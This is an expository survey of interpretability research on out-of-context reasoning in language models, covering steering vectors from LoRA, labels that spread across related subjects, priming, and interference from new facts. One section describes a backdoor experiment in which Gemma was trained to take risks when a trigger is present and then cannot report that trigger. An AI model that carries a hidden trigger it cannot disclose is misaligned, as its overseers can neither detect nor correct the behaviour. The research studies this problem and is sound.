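OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on its own servers, so the researchers couldn't examine what had changed inside. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model. They added a task that trains the model to always choose the riskier of two options, or always the safer one. One question offers a choice between a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and one that could get either 1,000 or none. The training data never label an option as risky, but the fine-tuned model correctly describes its own attitude to risk.

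Wang and colleagues used LoRA on either all the feed-forward layers or just one, and one was enough. The best layer was 22 for the risk task, 2 for the function 3x + 2 and 15 for Tokyo. On the function and city tasks, training all layers almost never led to correct answers about the function or city itself, probably because the larger adapter overfitted the training examples. Training a single layer worked on the Tokyo task only for layers 14 to 16.

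At rank 64, the rank used here, the vector that a LoRA adapter adds to a layer's output could point in many different directions depending on the layer's input. Wang and colleagues recorded this vector at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson, then compared all 780 pairs of the 40 vectors. For the cities, functions and risk tasks, nearly all the cosine similarities had an absolute value close to 1, which means the adapter was adding vectors along roughly the same line in both texts.

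This doesn't quite show that the adapter added the same vector, because cosine similarity ignores length and taking absolute values hides whether the adapter added or subtracted the direction. The evidence for a constant vector is better for the risk task. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, an earlier account of that experiment, compares about 90 tokens of a passage on poetry without taking absolute values, and finds similarities close to 1 for all but the first token.

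To test whether the shared direction was enough, Wang and colleagues extracted it from the adapter in two ways. One was to take the first principal component of 20 of the vectors, the direction that accounts for most of their variation. The other was to scale each vector to length 1 and average them. They then scaled each result to match the adapter's average strength along that direction and added it to the original model as a steering vector. On the function task, the extracted vectors worked in the early layers, but less reliably than LoRA and with poorer generalisation.

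They also trained a vector without LoRA, starting from random values and keeping all the model's weights frozen. On the risk, function and city tasks, vectors trained this way did as well as LoRA or better.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found much the same with other models and two more tasks. The models learned either to write insecure code or to steer a conversation so that the user would say a particular word. The table gives the share of answers in which the model showed awareness of what it had learned to do.

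| Method | Risky choices (%) | Insecure code (%) | Word game: "ring" (%) | Word game: "spring" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA of rank 32, all layers | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| LoRA of rank 1, one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 LoRA | 100 | 76 | 64 | 53 |
| Vector trained directly | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

A rank-1 adapter can only add multiples of one vector, so it had to learn a single direction. The informative result is that adding a fixed multiple of that vector worked nearly as well as letting the multiple vary with the text.

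### Why one vector can change many answers

Wang and colleagues offer what they call a "fuzzy hypothesis". The model already has a representation of Tokyo, and many circuits read it, including those that estimate distances, name countries and recall local dishes. Training on distances finds a vector that makes the distance circuits treat the codename as Tokyo. The other circuits read the same representation, so their answers change too.

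A rough calculation shows what this requires. Suppose training adds a vector b to the stream at the codename. For distance question i, let gᵢ be the gradient of the right answer's log-probability with respect to b, the direction in which a small change helps most. Starting from zero with learning rate η, one small step on each of n questions gives approximately

b = η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Now take a question that training never used, such as which country the city is in, and let q be the same gradient for the answer "Japan". Adding b changes the log-probability of "Japan" by about

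b · q = η × (g₁ · q + g₂ · q + … + gₙ · q)

The parts of the gradients that are specific to one question tend to cancel out, while the parts the questions share add up. If the shared part also raises "Japan", the model becomes more likely to name that country, even though training never gave it as an answer. This spread depends on overlap, as in the earlier formulas, so if the answers to country questions depend on an unrelated direction, b · q is near zero and the model learns only distances.

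This is better evidence for a shared representation than a successful ROME edit provides. ROME's search rewards producing the taught word, whereas this training rewarded only distances and directions, and the model still produced the city's name. A vector that only made certain trained answers more likely would have produced more numbers and compass points.

The experiments provide less evidence about where fine-tuning normally stores such a fact, because Wang and colleagues trained only feed-forward layers. A theoretical account in *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) instead attributes out-of-context reasoning to how training shapes attention's value and output matrices.

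### Added everywhere or only at the codename

When Wang and colleagues trained a vector directly, they added it at different tokens for different tasks. For the risk tasks, they added it at the last token before the answer, whatever the prompt was about. For cities and functions, they added it only at the tokens of the codename.

Unlike a general preference for risk, which can reasonably affect every choice the model makes, the location of City 50337 should affect only questions about that city. An adapter that pushed the residual stream towards Tokyo at every token might pass the test but also leak into answers about other cities. The vectors on the training example and on the passage about Nelson are similar, which suggests that the LoRA adapters were doing something like this. A later section covers the traces that training leaves on unrelated text.

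A constant vector also can't explain the original experiment with GPT-3.5, in which one model learned five cities. If the same vector is added at every codename, it can't distinguish the codename for Paris from the one for Lagos. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching one city or function at a time. Extending their account to five cities would require a separate vector for each codename, or one adapter that adds different vectors at different codenames.

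A vector at the codename works much like a new word. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) added words to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and trained only their input vectors. When one word was trained on requests for a "[new word] answer" paired with one-sentence replies, using it in a prompt made the model reply in about one sentence. The model could often describe what a new word meant, although no training example explained it. Hewitt and colleagues tested these descriptions by putting them in the prompt in place of the word. Across seven concepts, the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples, and the descriptions closed 83%.

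But the codename isn't always necessary. Treutlein and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on a mixture of two functions without naming either one. The model identified the right pair more often than the baseline, but still rarely. Since there was no name to carry the vector, training must have attached the information to something else, perhaps the format of the prompt. A vector confined to one name also wouldn't explain how an arbitrary label spreads from Paris to Munich, as in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), which the next section covers.

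### Vectors that don't look like the city

The learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with the difference between the model's vector for the real name, such as "Tokyo", and its vector for the codename. Wang and colleagues computed this difference vector by averaging over many uses of the real name. It was reasonable to expect a resemblance, because training might work by turning the codename into Tokyo, and adding the difference vector at the codename in early layers worked well. In their published comparison, which used functions, a learned vector was no closer to the difference vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Training with different random seeds also produced vectors that had little in common.

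Under the logit lens, the tokens closest to the vector extracted from the model trained to play safe included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The tokens closest to the Tokyo vector were fragments such as "teger" and "URI", with no apparent connection to the city.

These results fit the hypothesis poorly but don't refute it, because later layers may respond to only a small part of the vector. Suppose they respond only to the component along one direction, and two learned vectors each have a component of length 1 along it. If each also has an unrelated component of length 3, at right angles to the other's, their cosine similarity is only 0.1, yet both affect those layers in the same way. The interim report similarly suggests that many equivalent directions may steer the model towards safety, after finding a similarity of only about 0.5 between a directly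 trained safety vector and the one from LoRA.

The new words show that a learned vector can work without matching a human concept. Gemma gave "lack" as one of the synonyms for its new word for one-sentence answers. Asking for a "lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened replies from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

So the similarity of two vectors is a poor test of whether they share a representation, and it would be better to compare their effects on later layers. If different seeds all lead the model to Tokyo, the states they produce should become more alike from layer to layer. Bozoukov and colleagues found cosine similarities near zero between their vectors for risky choices and insecure code, but this means little when two vectors for the same function can differ just as much. Their more useful comparison was to apply each vector to the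 other task, where the model showed awareness of the relevant behaviour in only about 10–22% of answers. This suggests that the two tasks use separate representations rather than a general one for describing oneself.

### A trigger the model can't report

The account did worst on backdoors, which are triggers in the prompt that switch a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks when a trigger was present and to avoid them otherwise. With only a single vector added at the last token, the model chose correctly nearly every time on new questions of the same kind, even though the vector was the same with and without the trigger.

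Attention probably makes the behaviour depend on the trigger. The added vector changes the last position's attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens it attends to. If the trigger is in the prompt, attention may then bring back information that makes a risky choice more likely. In support of this, the trigger stopped working when Wang and colleagues restored the last position's original queries in all layers.

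However, the model could not report the trigger. When asked whether its behaviour depended on one, it did worse than Gemma had before training. GPT-4o had shown some ability to do this in an earlier experiment. The interim report suggests that the earlier result may have been luck, or that Gemma may be too small. The new result shows that a vector can produce a behaviour without giving the model a usable description of it. LoRA also failed, so the result is not evidence that this kind of self-report needs more than a vector.

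### An ability that comes and goes

The hypothesis depends on representations formed in pretraining, which may be less stable than the experiments on finished models suggest. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training* (September 2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues ran the function and city tasks on checkpoints of OLMo 3, copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining. After the same fine-tuning, some checkpoints identified the hidden function or city and others did not. The ability repeatedly appeared and disappeared during pretraining rather than simply growing, even though pretraining loss and scores on common benchmarks were stable.

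Wen and colleagues saw similar swings without fine-tuning. In one test, they prompted the 32-billion-parameter model with 90 unremarkable facts about Hitler, without naming him. From 2 trillion training tokens onwards, the model named him about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on further questions, such as who his doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. Identifying him was therefore not enough for the model to use what it knew about him.

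They conjecture that the representations behind this generalisation break and recover as general circuits compete with shallower ones for limited capacity. Random jitter is an unlikely cause of the swings, because in their checks one further step of pretraining barely changed the model's answers, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. But they ran these checks on prompting tests, so the checks support the conjecture only indirectly for codenamed cities.

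A checkpoint could fail the city task for two reasons. Its circuits for distances, countries and food might no longer read a common representation, or they might still read one, but the model learned to predict the distances some other way during fine-tuning. Adding the real city's vector at the codename, as Wang and colleagues did in Gemma, could help distinguish these cases. If a failing checkpoint then named the city, the shared representation would still be there, and the model would have learned the distances without using it.

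## Cities labelled with animals: arbitrary facts that spread to similar subjects

A vector attached to one codename can't explain how a fact taught about one city spreads to another city that the training text never mentions. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, by Faridoun Mehri and Hinrich Schütze (October 2026), tests this kind of spread with arbitrary facts. A model learns an animal for each of many places, such as "crab" for Paris and "zebra" for Tokyo. Every place in Europe has the crab and every place in Asia has the zebra, but the training text never states this rule. The researchers then ask the model about Munich, which is not in the training text.

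If the model answers "crab", it can't be repeating its training text, because none of that text linked Munich to a crab. It must have combined the new labels with something it had already learned about Munich. Mehri and Schütze call a previously learned fact active if it supports new learning in this way, and inert if the model can recall it but it doesn't provide such support in the task at hand.

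### Hidden rules and held-out places

The researchers start from a relation that the model has already learned, such as which continent a place is in. They replace each possible answer with a different animal, chosen at random, and fine-tune all the model's weights on the result. The training sentences are set in an invented novel where every place has an animal emblem, for example "The emblem of Italy shows the crab". These sentences make no false claims about the real world and contradict nothing the model has learned, so the task is easier than implanting a false belief. All the test questions concern the same novel, so the experiment measures spread between subjects, not between contexts.

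For each original answer, the researchers use at least four subjects for training and hold out at least one. The model sees each training subject in four wordings, 20 times each. The researchers test the held-out subjects in a fifth wording, which asks about a medallion instead of an emblem. By the end of training, every model gave the right animal for every training subject, so a model that fails on Munich has still learned the labels it was taught.

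The study compares three measures for each relation:

- Recall is the original model's accuracy on the original relation, such as completing "Paris is located in" with "Europe".
- Linear readability (the paper's term is "Pre-linearity") is how accurately a linear probe can predict the original answer from the original model's vector at the last token of the subject.
- Generalisation is the fine-tuned model's accuracy in giving the new labels to held-out subjects.

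To measure readability, the researchers compress each vector to 16 numbers, fit the probe on some of the training subjects, and test it on other training subjects. They subtract the score earned by always guessing the most common answer. This measurement does not use the held-out subjects.

All three measures include only answers that belong to the relation and weight each answer equally, however many subjects share it. A model that always answered "crab" would therefore score only 20% on a relation with five possible answers.

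### Being readable and being known

Mehri and Schütze ran this on 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and on 70 relations, such as the city where a company has its headquarters and which of five population bands a town falls into. The table shows how well recall and readability predicted generalisation across the relations, with the range over the 11 models.

| Predictor of generalisation | Correlation |
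|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability, with all four controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The four controls are recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects, and how often the subjects occur in a large collection of pretraining text. The choice of animals made little difference. On the smallest model, the researchers repeated the experiment with 13 other kinds of label, such as artefacts and locations, and the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. The correlation also hardly changed when they reassigned the animals at random and trained again.

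Recall is the weaker predictor, perhaps because a model can recall a fact in more than one way. The film experiments showed that a model can retrieve a co-star at the last token even when the vector at the actor's name contains nothing about the co-star. A fact retrieved only in this way would score well on recall but badly on readability. It would also be of little use for learning the animals if training attaches "crab" to what the vector at "Paris" contains, because this would help the model learn Munich's animal only through what the two cities' vectors have in common. Mehri and Schütze did not test this explanation.

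The earlier algebra, in which a training step spreads in proportion to the overlap between keys, may explain why readability predicts the spread so well. Each European place in the training set pushes the model's answer for Munich slightly towards "crab", each Asian place pushes it slightly towards "zebra", and the larger total wins. A linear classifier works in much the same way. The probe's task is therefore almost the same as the fine-tuning task, because it has to sort the same subjects into the same groups, and calling a group "Europe" or "crab" makes no difference to a linear classifier.

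This makes a high correlation less surprising but easier to interpret. Although fine-tuning could have changed any weight in the model, the labels spread about as far as a linear classifier on the model's existing vectors would predict.

This is still only a correlation. Anything that makes a grouping hard to learn from a few examples could lower both scores, and the four controls may not cover all such causes. The researchers did not test whether making a relation more readable makes its labels spread further. Yang and Park ran an intervention of that kind, but only on toy models of city geometry.

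### Which facts are readable

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) asked why some relations are easier to decode than others. For each relation, they used one linear map plus a constant to approximate everything OLMo 3 7B does between the subject and the answer. The approximation gave the model's own answer 87.5% of the time for the capitals of countries, but only 7.5% for the names of people's fathers.

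They then tried to predict this success rate from neutral prompts that didn't mention the relation, such as "Russia is known for". They took the subject's vector from each prompt and estimated which words it made the model likely to produce. The higher the model's answer ranked among those words, the better the linear map tended to work. The rank correlation across 28 relations was 0.74 in OLMo, and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. This suggests that a relation is readable largely because the model strongly associates the subject with the answer. Countries are strongly associated with their capitals, for example, but few people are known for who their father was.

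The pattern is much weaker for single facts. Within a relation, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.24. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this partly to mistaken identity. For example, the most prominent words for the actor Barry Sobel included "Jewish" and "Holocaust", which fit a Brazilian rabbi named Henry Sobel.

They also blame the common practice of scoring only the first token of an answer. When asked where people studied, the model gave "University" as its first token for 54 of 91 people, which doesn't identify the university. Mehri and Schütze score first tokens too. This is enough to tell their animal names apart, because each begins with a different token. But they treat original answers that share a first token as one answer, so for some relations the hidden rule may group subjects by the answer's spelling rather than its meaning.

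### What the wrong answers reveal

The fine-tuned models made 37,571 errors on held-out subjects, which give evidence about individual subjects rather than whole relations. Each wrong animal corresponds to a wrong answer to the original question. For example, answering "zebra" for Munich amounts to placing Munich in Asia.

Mehri and Schütze checked each error against several possible sources and split the credit when more than one matched. The sources included the probe's top three answers for that subject and the original model's top three. As a baseline, they randomly shuffled each fine-tuned model's wrong answers among its own errors. This keeps any general preference for certain animals but breaks the link between an animal and a subject.

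The probe's answers received credit for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% after shuffling. The original model's answers received credit for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. So when a fine-tuned model put a city in the wrong group, it often chose a group that the city's vector already resembled, even if the original model would not have given that answer when asked directly. But most errors did not match the probe's answers, so the vectors it reads explain only some of the errors.

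These results are hard to explain if training only made the model more likely to output certain animals, regardless of the city. A general preference for "crab" would apply to Munich and Osaka alike, so it couldn't determine which held-out place gets the crab and which gets the zebra, and accuracy would stay at chance under the study's scoring. It also wouldn't explain the gap between the real errors and the shuffled ones.

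There were still some output-level effects. The model apparently gave some subjects a label because it was common in training. The researchers attributed 5.0% of the errors to the most frequent label, compared with 1.9% when they replaced the wrong answers with random ones. This effect accounts for far fewer errors than the probe does.

### True implications and spurious ones

The animal labels spread within groupings that the model had learned in pretraining. *Generalization or Hallucination?*, by Yixiao Huang, Hanlin Zhu and colleagues (2025), shows that fine-tuning can also create a new grouping and spread a fact within it, whether or not the result makes sense.

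The researchers divided 100 invented people into five groups of 20. In one version, everyone in a group lived in the same city and spoke the language of that city. Training gave the city for all 100 people but the language for only four in each group. The researchers then tested whether the model would give the right language for the other 16. In four other versions, the pairing was spurious. One matched each city with the wrong language, and another matched people's country of birth with a programming language, such as Brazil with Assembly.

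The table shows the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 is the top rank. Five of the candidates were of the right kind, so a model that had learned only what kind of answer to give, and guessed among those five, would average 2.0.

| Model | City and true language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
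|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models extended the true pairing almost perfectly. They extended the spurious ones less reliably, but 17 of the 20 results are better than 2.0, some only slightly. The true pairing probably did better because pretraining had already linked Paris with French. For each model and pairing, Huang, Zhu and colleagues tried six learning rates and reported the one with the best test result, so all the figures are somewhat too favourable.

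They also ran a larger test with 500 real people, randomly pairing ten birthplaces with ten sports. Guessing among the sports would give an average rank of 4.5. The models averaged between 0.68 and 3.30, although Llama's results varied too widely between runs to be very informative.

### Why two matrices succeed where one fails

Huang, Zhu and colleagues then looked for the smallest model that behaves this way and found that a single attention layer is enough. Besides the output matrix O, attention has a value matrix, V, which turns each token into a vector that O then converts. Theorists often merge O and V into one matrix, W = OVᵀ, because the layer can still compute the same things, but merging them changes what the layer learns.

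Suppose Alice lives in Paris and speaks French. Raul also lives in Paris, and the training text doesn't mention his language. In this simple model, the score of an answer is the sum of one entry of W for the person and one for the relation. The entries for "speaks" raise the scores of all the languages equally, so only the entries for Raul can give French a higher score than Japanese.

With one combined matrix, the entry for Raul and French changes only when Raul appears in a training sentence. The only such sentence has the answer "Paris". Learning it raises Raul's entry for Paris and lowers his entries for all other answers, including French and Japanese, which fall by the same amount. Training therefore doesn't make the model favor either language for Raul.

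With separate matrices, V gives each person a vector, O gives each answer a vector, and a person's score for an answer is the dot product of the two. Training then links French to Raul in three steps:

1. The sentences about Alice pull her vector towards the vectors for "Paris" and "French". They also pull both of those towards hers, so "Paris" and "French" come to point partly in the same direction.
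2. The sentence about Raul pulls his vector towards "Paris".
3. Since "French" points partly in that direction, Raul's score for "French" rises too, and it rises more than his score for "Japanese".

In an experiment with 80 subjects in 20 groups, the design with separate matrices and the design with one matrix both learned the training facts perfectly. Only the design with separate matrices also got the missing implications right.

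### The nuclear norm

The same result follows from which of the many possible solutions training tends to reach. Once a model gets every training example right, further training mostly makes the weights larger. Under certain conditions, they grow in the direction of the smallest solution that puts each right answer ahead of every wrong one by a fixed margin. But "smallest" means something different for the two designs.

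With a single matrix, training minimises the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With separate matrices O and V, training minimises their combined size, which amounts to minimising the nuclear norm of their product. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, each of which measures the strength of one independent direction that the matrix uses to turn inputs into outputs. Adding a second, weak direction barely increases the Frobenius norm, because that norm depends on the square of the direction's strength. The nuclear norm increases in proportion to the strength itself, so reusing an existing direction often keeps the norm smaller.

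A simplified version of the example, without the wrong answers, shows the effect. Suppose training requires three of the four scores to be 1 and leaves the fourth, x, free.

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest when x = 0, so Raul gets no French. The nuclear norm of a two-by-two matrix has a simple formula, which here gives

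√(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|)

This is about 2.24 when x = 0 and 2 when x = 1. When x = 1, the two rows are identical, so one direction, roughly "person from Paris", is enough to answer both questions.

If there are four people like Raul for every one like Alice, the best value of x falls to 0.5. In general, it is the square root of the ratio of Alices to Rauls, up to a maximum of 1. It stays above zero as long as the training data includes the language of at least one person in the group, which fits the finding that four examples per group were enough for the larger models.

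The calculation doesn't depend on what the second row means. If the row stood for "Java" instead of "French", the numbers would be the same, and the model would predict from Alice coding in Java that Raul does too. The mathematics covers one layer with a simplified form of attention, and the result for separate matrices also assumes fixed attention weights. It shows that this preference is enough to produce both kinds of inference in a very small model, but not that the preference produces them in Llama.

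### Learning the group before the label

In that analysis, the model learns everything at once. In the animal experiment, it knew the continents long before it saw a crab. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, studied whether the order matters. In their example, a model learns that pikas and finches both have feathers and that pikas are birds, and the test is whether it concludes that finches are birds. (Pikas are actually small mammals, but the study measures only whether the attribute transfers, not whether it is true.)

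In a simplified transformer, learning what two animals share provably gives them nearly parallel vectors, so an attribute learned later for one also applies to the other. If the model learns that pikas are birds before it learns that they share a feature with finches, it can fit all the training facts and still not transfer the attribute. This failure is almost inevitable in the simplified model because the second phase of training adjusts only the final layer and can no longer bring the two vectors together. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters broadly agreed with the theory, which would help explain why the animal labels spread so readily between places that pretraining had already grouped together.

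### One behaviour, scored in two ways

Mehri and Schütze count "crab" for Munich as a success, while Huang, Zhu and colleagues count Java for Raul as a hallucination. Yet both models had learned a label for some members of a group and extended it to another member, and the training text justified neither conclusion. Munich could easily have had a different label, so "crab" counts as correct only because the experimenters' rule happened to cover Munich.

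This makes it doubtful that training could remove only the false inferences, if the useful ones depend on the same overlap between vectors. Mehri and Schütze argue that it may be a mistake to treat every claim that goes beyond the training text as an error. If a model is trained on text saying that Mary grew up in France, went to French schools and writes books in French, it should infer that French is her native language, even though no text states this and the inference could be wrong.

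The spurious inferences were about people whose programming language or favourite music the model had no other information about. Kaplan and colleagues found with their invented place names that the same kind of overlap can also change answers the model used to get right.

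## Vermilion and an invented place: new facts that disturb unrelated answers

The animal labels replaced nothing when they spread to Munich, because the model had no earlier emblem for the city. But a new fact can also spread to questions that the model already answered well. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained language models on single odd texts to look for such effects. One text, a fantasy about hurricanes, ends by linking joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model began to call sand, human skin and polluted water vermilion, describing the water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

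Training may have made "vermilion" a more likely answer to any question about colour. Or questions about colour may produce internal vectors similar to the one the model had when it learned the word. Sun and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations with their measurements, but two 2026 studies of models' internals come closer to doing so.

### Measuring priming

Sun and colleagues call the effect priming, a psychology term for the influence of one experience on the response to a later, related one. To study it, they created Outlandish, a set of 1,320 short texts, most of them written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, three for each of four themes: colours (mauve, vermilion and purple), places, jobs and foods. The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain facts to fantasies and sentences with their words in random order.

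The researchers trained the model on one text at a time, restarting from the original model for each. For 20 to 40 consecutive batches, each batch of eight examples contained the text once and seven examples of ordinary training material. They tested the model on prompts that shared the keyword's theme but were otherwise unrelated to the text, such as "The color of the sand typically is".

The priming score is the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over the test prompts. For example, if the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.01% to 1% on one prompt and from 0.1% to 0.2% on another, the ratios are 100 and 2, and the score is their average, 51.

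Sun and colleagues compared eight possible predictors of priming, all measurable before training, including the text's length and how hard it was to read. The best predictor was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in context before it was trained on the text. Keywords with a probability below about 10⁻³ caused priming, while more probable ones caused very little. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. In PaLM 2, the pattern was clear after the model had seen a text only three times, with 20 batches between showings.

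### What a score for one word can tell us

Priming was much weaker, but still present, on prompts from another theme, such as questions about countries after training on "vermilion". So the model had not become equally more likely to output "vermilion" everywhere. But either a new preference for vermilion among colours or overlap between vectors would produce this pattern. The vectors could overlap because the hurricane text and the test prompts both use "the color" shortly before the answer.

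The score also measures only the keyword. If "scarlet" and "red" became more likely along with "vermilion", that would suggest a change in meaning and not just in one word's probability. Sun and colleagues propose extending the score to synonyms and related terms.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers either. A word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100, but the model will still almost never output it. But Sun and colleagues checked text sampled from the model and found that keywords with higher scores appeared in it more often. On some prompts, the keyword replaced an answer to which the model had previously given a high probability.

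Surprising words may cause more priming because the model has to change more to learn them. To reach a probability of 50%, a word's score relative to the alternatives has to rise by about 11.5 if it starts at 10⁻⁵, by 6.9 if it starts at 10⁻³, and by 2.2 if it starts at 0.1. A larger rise would cause more priming if a fixed share of it carried over to other prompts. Priming did grow in step with memorisation over the first five training steps in PaLM 2, as this explanation predicts, but not in Gemma or Llama. The explanation also doesn't account for a threshold near 10⁻³, and Sun and colleagues say they still don't know the mechanism.

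### Gentler texts and smaller updates

If a keyword's low prior probability causes priming, making the keyword less surprising should reduce the priming. Sun and colleagues tested this by having Gemini rewrite texts so that they led up to the keyword. One text claimed that ripe bananas are vermilion. The rewritten version first says that they are bright red-orange instead of yellow, then calls this colour vermilion. The claim stays the same, but the added context makes "vermilion" much easier to predict.

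The researchers rewrote the 48 texts that had caused the most priming. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Because the researchers had picked the texts with the most extreme scores, some decline was likely anyway. But ordinary rewording and spelling out the claim's consequences both lowered the scores less, so selection can't explain the whole decline. The rewriting also changes the words just before "vermilion", which changes the internal vector at which the model learns the word. The experiment supports the idea that surprise helps cause priming, but doesn't show how.

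Sun and colleagues found the other remedy by accident. After training a model on a text, they undid the largest 8% of the changes to its weights. Priming fell by 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama, while memorisation stayed largely intact. PaLM 2 also predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. When they kept only the largest 15% of the changes, the model retained both the text and the priming. So the model stored the text redundantly across its weights, while priming depended more on the largest changes.

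### Losing old facts while learning new ones

Outlandish tests one text at a time, but developers usually fine-tune on thousands of examples, some of which contain facts that are new to the model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) investigated how such facts affect what a model already knows. They asked a PaLM 2 model each question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

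The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it learned the unknown ones. When half the training examples were known and half unknown, accuracy peaked at 43.0% and fell to 38.8% once the model had learned all of them. A linear formula fitted the results well. Accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points each time the model learned unknown examples amounting to 10% of the training set. Learning the same number of known examples raised it by nearly as much.

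Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a habit of giving answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. Consistent with this, the loss of accuracy disappeared when they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". But this also left the model no new facts to store, so it would have prevented interference between facts as well.

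Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They tested the model on other facts that it had known very well before training. Accuracy on these reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed near 96% when the training data contained only known facts. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters lost 11 to 12 points. Accuracy fell further, from about 64% to 43%, on facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B had recalled correctly only some of the time.

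### Why Milan moves towards Greece

Kaplan and colleagues attribute most of this loss to interference between subjects with similar keys. The earlier formula for a single training step comes from their model of factual recall. In that model, a matrix W holds all the facts, and an answer with output direction y has the score y · Wk for a subject with key k.

Training on a new fact with the right answer t reduces the loss −log p(t), where p(y) is the softmax probability of an answer y. The derivative of this loss with respect to a score is p(y) for each wrong answer and p(t) − 1 for the right one. The derivative of the score itself with respect to W is ykᵀ. Multiplying the two and adding up over all answers gives the gradient

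(e − t)kᵀ

where e is, as before, the average output direction under the model's current prediction. One training step with learning rate η moves W the opposite way:

ΔW = η(t − e)kᵀ

The change in W has rank one, like ROME's, but lacks ROME's adjustment for directions common in ordinary text. For an old subject with key k′, the output changes by ΔWk′ = η(t − e)(k · k′). The dot product of this output change with a candidate answer's direction gives the earlier formula.

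Suppose the model learns that the invented town of Bergadena is in Greece, and that this raises the score for "Greece" by 6 relative to other countries for any subject with exactly Bergadena's key. For Milan, "Italy" starts out 3 ahead of "Greece". If the overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan is 0.8, "Greece" gains 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 for Milan, and the model now answers that Milan is in Greece. If the new place is instead called Loc_fcfb46ee and its overlap with Milan is only 0.1, "Greece" gains 0.6 and the answer stays "Italy". This also suggests why insecure facts are disturbed more, since a smaller gain is enough to overturn an answer with a smaller lead.

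### From a thousand invented places to a million

Kaplan and colleagues varied both the similarity of the invented names to real ones and the number of new facts, from 1,000 to a million. When the names were blends such as Bergadena, the model's accuracy on real places fell steeply as the number of facts grew, dropping 39 points at a million. When the names were random codes, accuracy never fell by more than 4 points, although the model learned all the new facts. If new facts had simply crowded out old ones, a million facts with random codes should have lowered accuracy far more.

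The kind of answer made almost no difference. In another test with a million facts, Kaplan and colleagues paired blended names and code names with three kinds of answer: real countries, invented country names and random codes. For all three, the model lost 38 to 41 points with the blended names and about 4 with the code names. This is evidence against a general habit of answering without support, because every version gave the model equal practice at answering questions about unfamiliar places. But the model may still have learned a narrower habit of guessing when a name looks like a place.

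A linear probe gave the blended names an average probability of 0.71 of being cities, compared with 0.29 for the codes, so the untrained model represented the two differently. But the blended names also share word fragments with real names, so we can't tell from this experiment whether similar spelling or similar meaning caused the damage.

The measured similarities fit the theory less neatly than the ordering of the four kinds of name suggests. In the theory, pushes from many new facts partly cancel, so their typical combined effect grows with the square root of the product of the number of facts and the average squared overlap. If the average similarities given earlier (0.71 for the blends and 0.45 for the codes) are used as the overlaps, this is about 71 for 10,000 blends and 450 for a million codes. The million codes should therefore have done much more damage, but they caused a drop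 of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the 10,000 blends. Kaplan and colleagues use the theory only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much, but with these similarities as the overlaps, even the predicted order is wrong.

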